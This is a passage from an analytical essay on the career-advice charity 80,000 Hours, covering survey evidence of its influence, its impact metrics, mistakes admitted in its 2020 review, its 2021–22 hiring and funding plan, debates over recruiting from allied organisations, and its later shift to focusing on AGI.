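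Respondents then rated 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot". They could use each extreme no more than three times. Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into points and added them up. It also calculated totals that gave more weight to the people whose careers it thought most valuable. None of the 34 got more than 10% of the points, though the highest scorer got about 40 times as many as the lowest.

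Rose placed 80,000 Hours in a small group that did well across several ways of counting. The group also included the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university EA groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Rose's finding supports Todd's belief that the organisation was useful to promising longtermists, without relying on his staff's interviews or ratings.

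The survey doesn't show how useful 80,000 Hours was. It reached people who had got into this kind of work, and missed most of those who had tried and given up or had never got started. Rose thought that most of the effects it recorded happened between 2015 and 2018, so it is better evidence about the strong year of 2017 than about the programmes in 2020. The survey also wasn't completely separate from the organisations it assessed. Leaders at several of them, including 80,000 Hours, had commented on the design, and respondents knew that a major funder would see their names next to their answers.

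The EA Survey, which is open to anyone in the movement, found similar results in a less select group. Koehler cited its finding that 50.7% of respondents in 2020 called 80,000 Hours important for getting involved in EA. *EA Survey 2020*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, reports that 37.1% named the 80,000 Hours website among the largest influences on their ability to do good, and 20.6% named the podcast. Personal contacts ranked just above the website, at 38.7%.

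Of the factors listed, 80,000 Hours was also the second most commonly chosen negative influence on people's involvement in EA, at 9.6%, after personal contacts at 13.2%. Rethink Priorities thought this was probably because more people had come across these two than the others. That is plausible, and the positive answers were far more common. Still, the figure is much higher than in 80,000 Hours' own user survey two years later, in which Koehler reported that 26 of 2,138 respondents (about 1%) said 80,000 Hours had reduced their impact. They mentioned becoming demoralised and choosing careers that suited them badly. The two surveys asked different questions, and Koehler warned that the people who choose to answer a user survey are not a fair sample.

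All of these surveys show influence more clearly than impact. If 80,000 Hours persuades someone to move from global health to AI safety, that person may well name it as the largest influence on their career, but whether the world is better off depends on the value of the two jobs. It is also hard to separate the influence of 80,000 Hours from that of other organisations. In an extract from the 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours reported that 59% of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans, although 61% named 80,000 Hours as the most influential and only 7% named the Centre.

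### How 80,000 Hours measures impact now

The 2020 case studies were still the latest in March 2023. In the discussion under 80,000 Hours' two-year review, Mayer said donors and staff tended either to give such analyses little weight or to prefer looking at the raw evidence themselves. Staff had made a rough internal update and thought cost-effectiveness per FTE had fallen, but did not know by how much.

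The organisation had come to weigh six kinds of evidence rather than rely on one number. These were Open Philanthropy's survey, the EA Survey, its own user survey, the case studies, data on how people use its services, and impressions of the quality of its work. Koehler called the DIPY estimates "only very rough" and said staff did not put much weight on them. For regular reporting, staff used lead metrics, such as hours spent on the website or clicks on job vacancies, because these are easy to measure and were expected to lead to plan changes later.

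Simple counts made up most of the figures when 80,000 Hours (2025) reviewed the period from 2023 to mid-2025, and it gave no new totals for DIPYs or CBPCs. Even these counts can differ between reviews. In the new table, advising calls rise from 284 in 2020 to 1,423 in 2022, a fivefold increase, but 80,000 Hours had said in its previous review that the one-on-one team's calls tripled. It noted that some figures differed from those in earlier reviews because it had changed how it tracked them.

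For two programmes, 80,000 Hours also counted people who had found work. It knew of 142 people who found a job or another opportunity, such as a grant or a volunteer project, through the job board in 2024, and thought the true number might be up to three times as high. That count doesn't measure how many would have found the same opening elsewhere. For headhunting, now called sourcing, it used a stricter test. In the first part of 2025, staff found 15 cases where an organisation hired someone from their lists whom it had not been considering and who had not applied by another route.

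The broader surveys were still favourable. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important for getting involved in EA, and 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good. But in 2025, 80,000 Hours analysed the $4.8 million it had spent on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, and concluded that they were not attracting especially promising people as cheaply as it wanted. It decided to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million, and has since hired a full-time analyst, Victoria Brook, to study what its programmes achieve.

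## Which mistakes did the review admit, and how did its growth plan turn out?

80,000 Hours added five mistakes to its public list with the 2020 review. It had misled readers about how much it cared about AI, and it had hired too few people. The other three were lapses in running the website and podcast, and were easier to fix.

### The impression that only AI mattered

From about 2017 to 2019, 80,000 Hours gave many readers the impression that it wanted almost everyone to work on AI and cared little about other longtermist problems. As an example, it quoted a November 2019 post, *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?*, in which a user called EarlyVelcro complained that the key ideas page now put one idea above the rest, "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". EarlyVelcro thought this was poor advice, because advanced AI might be decades away and hardly any reader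 could become a safety researcher. Some leading researchers also expected AI to be safe by default. One of them replied that his 90% estimate still left a 10% chance of catastrophe, which was worth reducing.

Todd answered that only two of the page's nine priority career paths were directly about AI safety. Another reader found this slightly disingenuous, since several of the other paths could help AI safety indirectly. Howie Lempel conceded more than Todd, saying that the page could give the wrong impression because most of the alternatives on it were about building general capacity, and that the past year's content had been particularly heavy on AI.

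In early 2020, Brenton Mayer asked several highly engaged members of the EA community how much they thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers relative to other longtermist careers, and then asked the staff. The community members' answers were two to five times too high. For example, if staff thought one AI career was worth two in biosecurity (an invented figure), these members would have guessed between four and ten. They also thought 80,000 Hours wanted about twice as large a share of the community to work on AI as it did. The poll was small and informal, but these people knew the organisation well, so careless reading probably doesn't explain their error.

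To correct the impression, 80,000 Hours released a podcast episode with Ben Garfinkel that discussed concerns about EA's focus on AI. It also published broader lists of problems and careers, which Rob Wiblin promoted on the EA Forum and Facebook. Staff had been considering some of these steps before the poll. They decided against simply announcing that most people in EA should not work on AI, because they did not want to scare people away from the problem they still ranked first. An earlier post about earning to give (taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary) had spread a far stronger message than they intended.

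Even the moderate remedy may have gone too far, since 80,000 Hours said in a July 2022 note that its recent content had probably understated how highly it ranked AI.

80,000 Hours has since moved much further towards AI. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people are paid for. It thought AGI could arrive within a decade, sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and wanted to help people influence it before governments settled the laws and norms. It would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. Old articles would stay online, and the job board would still list other roles, but more selectively. 80,000 Hours accepted that this would leave other fields more neglected and suggested that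 someone else start, for instance, a careers service for nuclear security.

The announcement originally mentioned AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours changed the wording in early 2026 because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it considered neither more than 50% likely.

80,000 Hours has also broadened its view of what could go wrong with AI. For years its main article on AI risk was mostly about systems that pursue their own goals. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it ranked a second danger, that a small group might use AI to seize power, near the top. It called its focus on AI "a significant bet", since progress might stall or the risks might turn out lower than it believed. By May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) considered the dangers of advanced AI the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin".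 It still describes itself as cause-neutral, meaning that it would work on something else if it stopped believing this.

EarlyVelcro's description is therefore much closer to the truth now than it was in 2019. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016, and in 2020 it admitted that readers had misjudged the size of the gap between AI and other problems. People who went into AI safety because of that misunderstanding made a good choice by the organisation's present standards, but largely by accident, since staff at the time would have been glad to see some of them in other fields.

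### Forms, a podcast feed and a newsletter prompt

Around 2017, 80,000 Hours put a form on its website for people who wanted advice on becoming China specialists. The form said "speak to us", but the adviser was an outside contractor. When he started, 80,000 Hours had no policy of replying to applicants it turned down, and nobody told him when it adopted one. In mid-2020, 80,000 Hours learned that at least one person had received no reply and assumed that its main advising service had rejected them. By then about 200 people had filled in the form. Staff then found that they were not carefully checking around five other forms, which several hundred people had completed.

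Some of these people probably believed that 80,000 Hours had rejected them without replying. The organisation thought this could have put some of them off EA altogether, and had probably kept some excellent candidates from applying for advice. It linked the China form to the main advising application and asked the contractor to go through the old responses for people worth contacting. He would also send rejection emails saying that only he had read the application. Staff replaced the other forms with links to the advising application.

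The podcast mistake affected fewer people, but it broke 80,000 Hours' promise to let guests hear an episode before release and to cut anything they ask it to remove. Staff listened to rough cuts on a private feed, and for a time in mid-2020 anyone could find that feed by searching in the app Podcast Addict. Some people downloaded a rough cut of one episode, including material that 80,000 Hours had agreed to remove.

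Libsyn, the company that hosted the feed, had wrongly told staff that nobody could find the feed without its exact address. 80,000 Hours was not sure what it should have done differently, but thought it might have trusted Libsyn too readily or not searched hard enough for a more private service. It apologised to the guest and moved the feed to another company.

The newsletter mistake was more deliberate. Staff removed the homepage's sign-up prompt because they thought it annoyed visitors, harmed the brand and mostly attracted people who would not read the emails. They expected sign-ups to fall, but in the roughly eight months that sign-ups were down 40%, nobody checked whether the lost subscribers were less interested. When staff found that people who had joined through the prompt opened the emails about as often as everyone else, 80,000 Hours restored the prompt. It now thinks removing the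 prompt was probably wrong, though it never worked out how much the prompt had harmed the brand.

Peter Hartree, the tech lead, concluded afterwards that he had been overconfident and should have done more analysis first. 80,000 Hours had already noted that he had too many responsibilities. In late 2020 it made Peter McIntyre head of growth, partly so that someone would watch the website's statistics more closely.

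### Missing the hiring goal

The last mistake, which Todd counted among the bigger ones of the year, was hiring fewer people than planned, and Hartree's workload was also part of it. 80,000 Hours had aimed to add 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff in 2020 and added about one. It blamed this partly on teams not prioritising hiring enough and partly on errors in how they hired.

The internal systems team, which Mayer headed, ran two hiring rounds, in late 2019 and early 2020, and hired nobody. It had looked for people with experience as office managers or personal assistants. The team later decided that it should have put less weight on experience and looked for unusually capable people who shared the organisation's mission, since they could take on much more responsibility over time.

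80,000 Hours met several candidates for technical work in 2019 and tried out two contractors that autumn, but did not run a proper hiring round until October 2020. It made one offer, which the candidate turned down in January 2021. 80,000 Hours thought it should have started in the first half of 2019. Because it waited, it had nobody ready to replace Hartree, who was planning to leave in 2021.

It is unclear how many people 80,000 Hours hired. It writes that it made only one hire in its "2020 metric year", Luisa Rodriguez, who was due to start in summer 2021. But it also writes that the internal systems team hired someone called Sashika in September 2020, after changing its approach, and it does not reconcile the two statements.

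80,000 Hours added that it would rather miss a hiring target than hire someone mediocre, and Todd said recent hires had been better than expected. That is a fair reason to turn down weak candidates, but it doesn't excuse waiting more than a year to advertise a job the organisation knew it needed to fill.

### The plan for 2021 and 2022

Despite the shortfall, Todd proposed to grow much faster. He planned to add 12 full-time-equivalent staff to a core team of 14, with 4.5 joining in 2021 and 7.5 in 2022. He sought funding for only 10.25 (3.75 in 2021 and 6.5 in 2022) because he did not expect to hire more than that in practice.

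The budget required $1.73 million in donor commitments over two years. With that money, 80,000 Hours would not have to raise more until December 2022. Todd expected to get the full amount from existing commitments and donors he was already talking to, so he made no public appeal.

Todd also reorganised management so that four people reported to him: the team heads Koehler, Bowerman and Mayer, and the new chief of staff, Lempel, who managed Wiblin. He thought growth would be well worth the money if plan changes per FTE held up as he expected.

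### Hiring from allied organisations

Many of the people best suited to work at 80,000 Hours already had jobs at other EA organisations. Within hours of Todd's announcement on the EA Forum, an anonymous commenter asked how 80,000 Hours weighed hiring such people against its mission of filling jobs at those same organisations. The commenter had heard that 80,000 Hours sometimes approached employees whom those organisations badly needed to keep. Habiba Islam, for example, had come from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had reportedly been very pleased to hire her.

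Michelle Hutchinson declined to discuss a particular colleague, but wrote that she hated it when hiring made things difficult for others with the same aims. She thought that anyone considering a move should compare the good they do in their present job with the value of all the jobs they could help to fill at 80,000 Hours, and then subtract the harm caused by the disruption. She also worried that people used to taking career advice from 80,000 Hours might mistake a job offer for a researched opinion about where they would do the most good. Staff therefore tried to say when they were recruiting and when they were advising, to admit their bias, and to avoid comparing the impact of the two jobs.

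Hutchinson's own career had shaped her view. After she had spent about six years at Giving What We Can and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, 80,000 Hours asked whether she knew any good candidates for an advising job, and she asked to apply herself. She thought it was a shame that nobody had suggested the job to her sooner. She had offered Islam a role in the same spirit, and believed that the employee should make the decision.

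Gregory Lewis, the biosecurity researcher who had discussed COVID-19 on the podcast, went further in the comments under Todd's post, although he had worked at the institute that lost Islam. He imagined an organisation that rejects its best applicant because it thinks the applicant should stay with their current employer. The applicant loses a job they wanted, and the organisation has to appoint someone worse. Its donors, who gave money for the best available staff, have in effect donated to the other employer without knowing it. Lewis thought the applicant was probably a better judge of where to work than the organisation.

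Lewis thought much the same of milder agreements, such as promises not to approach each other's staff. They tend to hold down pay and working conditions and make it harder for good employees to find employers that suit them. In many countries they may also break competition law. Lewis thought it was fine to change jobs for a higher salary, and that an organisation that keeps losing people should become a better place to work or accept the losses.

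This is a strong argument against agreements between employers, but the anonymous commenter had asked a narrower question. Unlike most employers who poach staff, 80,000 Hours also gives career advice to people it might hire. Hutchinson's safeguards address that conflict of interest, but they depend on staff being candid about their own bias. The review's DIPY figures for advising could also make almost any hire look justified, though they are averages, and one more adviser might add less.

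The subject came up again when the chief economist of IDinsight, a global development nonprofit, complained that EA organisations were trying to recruit several of its key staff. In *Is Headhunting within EA Appropriate?*, he argued that moving someone between two equally good organisations achieves nothing. Luisa, who did headhunting for 80,000 Hours, replied that one of the recruiting emails had probably come from her. She pointed out that, unlike ordinary headhunters, 80,000 Hours earned no fee when someone took the job, which made it easier to be neutral.

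Others in that discussion raised a problem Lewis had barely mentioned, which is that new employees can take a year or more to become useful, and an organisation that pays for this may lose them to one that did not. The employee who decides to leave does not bear that cost. If this happened often, organisations might train fewer people. Still, most commenters preferred letting people hear about other jobs, and the economist eventually agreed that refusing to hire from friendly organisations would be wrong. He wanted headhunters to inform people without trying to persuade them, and to warn the other employer first.

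### What happened to the plan

According to 80,000 Hours, its core team grew from 14 FTE in December 2020 to 25 in December 2022. The increase of 11 was one fewer than Todd had planned and slightly more than he had budgeted for. Almost all of it came in the second year. Yearly figures that 80,000 Hours published later, which include contractors, show a slightly smaller total increase.

| Year | Planned increase (FTE) | Budgeted increase (FTE) | Actual increase, including contractors (FTE) |
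|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 1.4 |
| 2022 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Total | 12 | 10.25 | 9.4 |

80,000 Hours thus fell far short of its plan again in the first year, which the totals for December 2022 don't show. Some of the people hired in 2021 must have been replacements, since the web team alone lost two senior members that year. The organisation also got less work done over the two years than the plan implied, because most of the new staff arrived in the second year.

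Annual costs rose from about $3.15 million in 2020 to $3.41 million in 2021 and $6.66 million in 2022. Marketing spending grew by about $2.5 million in 2022, which would explain most of that year's increase, but 80,000 Hours had also underestimated the cost of a bigger team. It had meant to finish 2022 with enough money for another 12 months, and it says it miscalculated how much that would take. It budgeted for salaries to rise 7% between 2021 and 2022, but they rose 15%. It also left out the cost of altering the office to fit more people and assumed a smaller rise in spending for 2023 than it usually would.

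As a result, it decided to raise another $1.25 million in mid-2022, about six months before Todd had expected to need more money. That was nearly three-quarters of the original $1.73 million. The software that estimated its reserves had also failed in 2021, and staff did not notice for some months. No programme seems to have suffered from either problem, but both would have been more dangerous if donors had been less willing to give.

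It is harder to say whether the extra staff produced as many plan changes as Todd had assumed, because 80,000 Hours' only evidence was its rough internal update.

Todd stepped down as chief executive in May 2022, before the plan was complete, and Lempel replaced him. That November, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. 80,000 Hours had held him up as a good example of earning to give, which it now deeply regrets. Lempel left to run 80,000 Hours' parent charity, Effective Ventures, during the crisis, and Mayer took over temporarily. Bowerman became chief executive in January 2024, so three of the four people who reported to Todd under the 2020 plan have since led the organisation. 80,000 Hours said the long period of temporary arrangements had made ambitious planning harder. It still kept growing, and had 50 staff by early 2026, according to its *Half-year update*.

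### Why there was no review for 2021

80,000 Hours did not publish a review of 2021 until March 2023, when it covered 2021 and 2022 together. A reader, Vaidehi Agarwalla, asked why, since the 2020 review had contained several big changes of view that seemed to call for a follow-up. Mayer replied in the comments on the two-year review that combining the years had saved hundreds of hours of staff time. In 2021 staff had written only a short internal review, which deliberately avoided large strategic questions, and 80,000 Hours had not been raising money that year. Mayer regretted that it had not announced the decision at the time.

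80,000 Hours writes its reviews partly for donors, so it has less reason to publish one when it isn't asking for funds. It considered skipping the 2025 review for that reason, but released a shorter one instead. It now publishes brief updates every six months, according to its *Organisational reviews*.

Readers hear sooner how the programmes are doing but learn less about what went wrong. 80,000 Hours last updated its list of mistakes in early 2023 and now refers readers to the reviews. It said that keeping the 2025 review short had made it sound more positive, partly because problems are harder to write about clearly.
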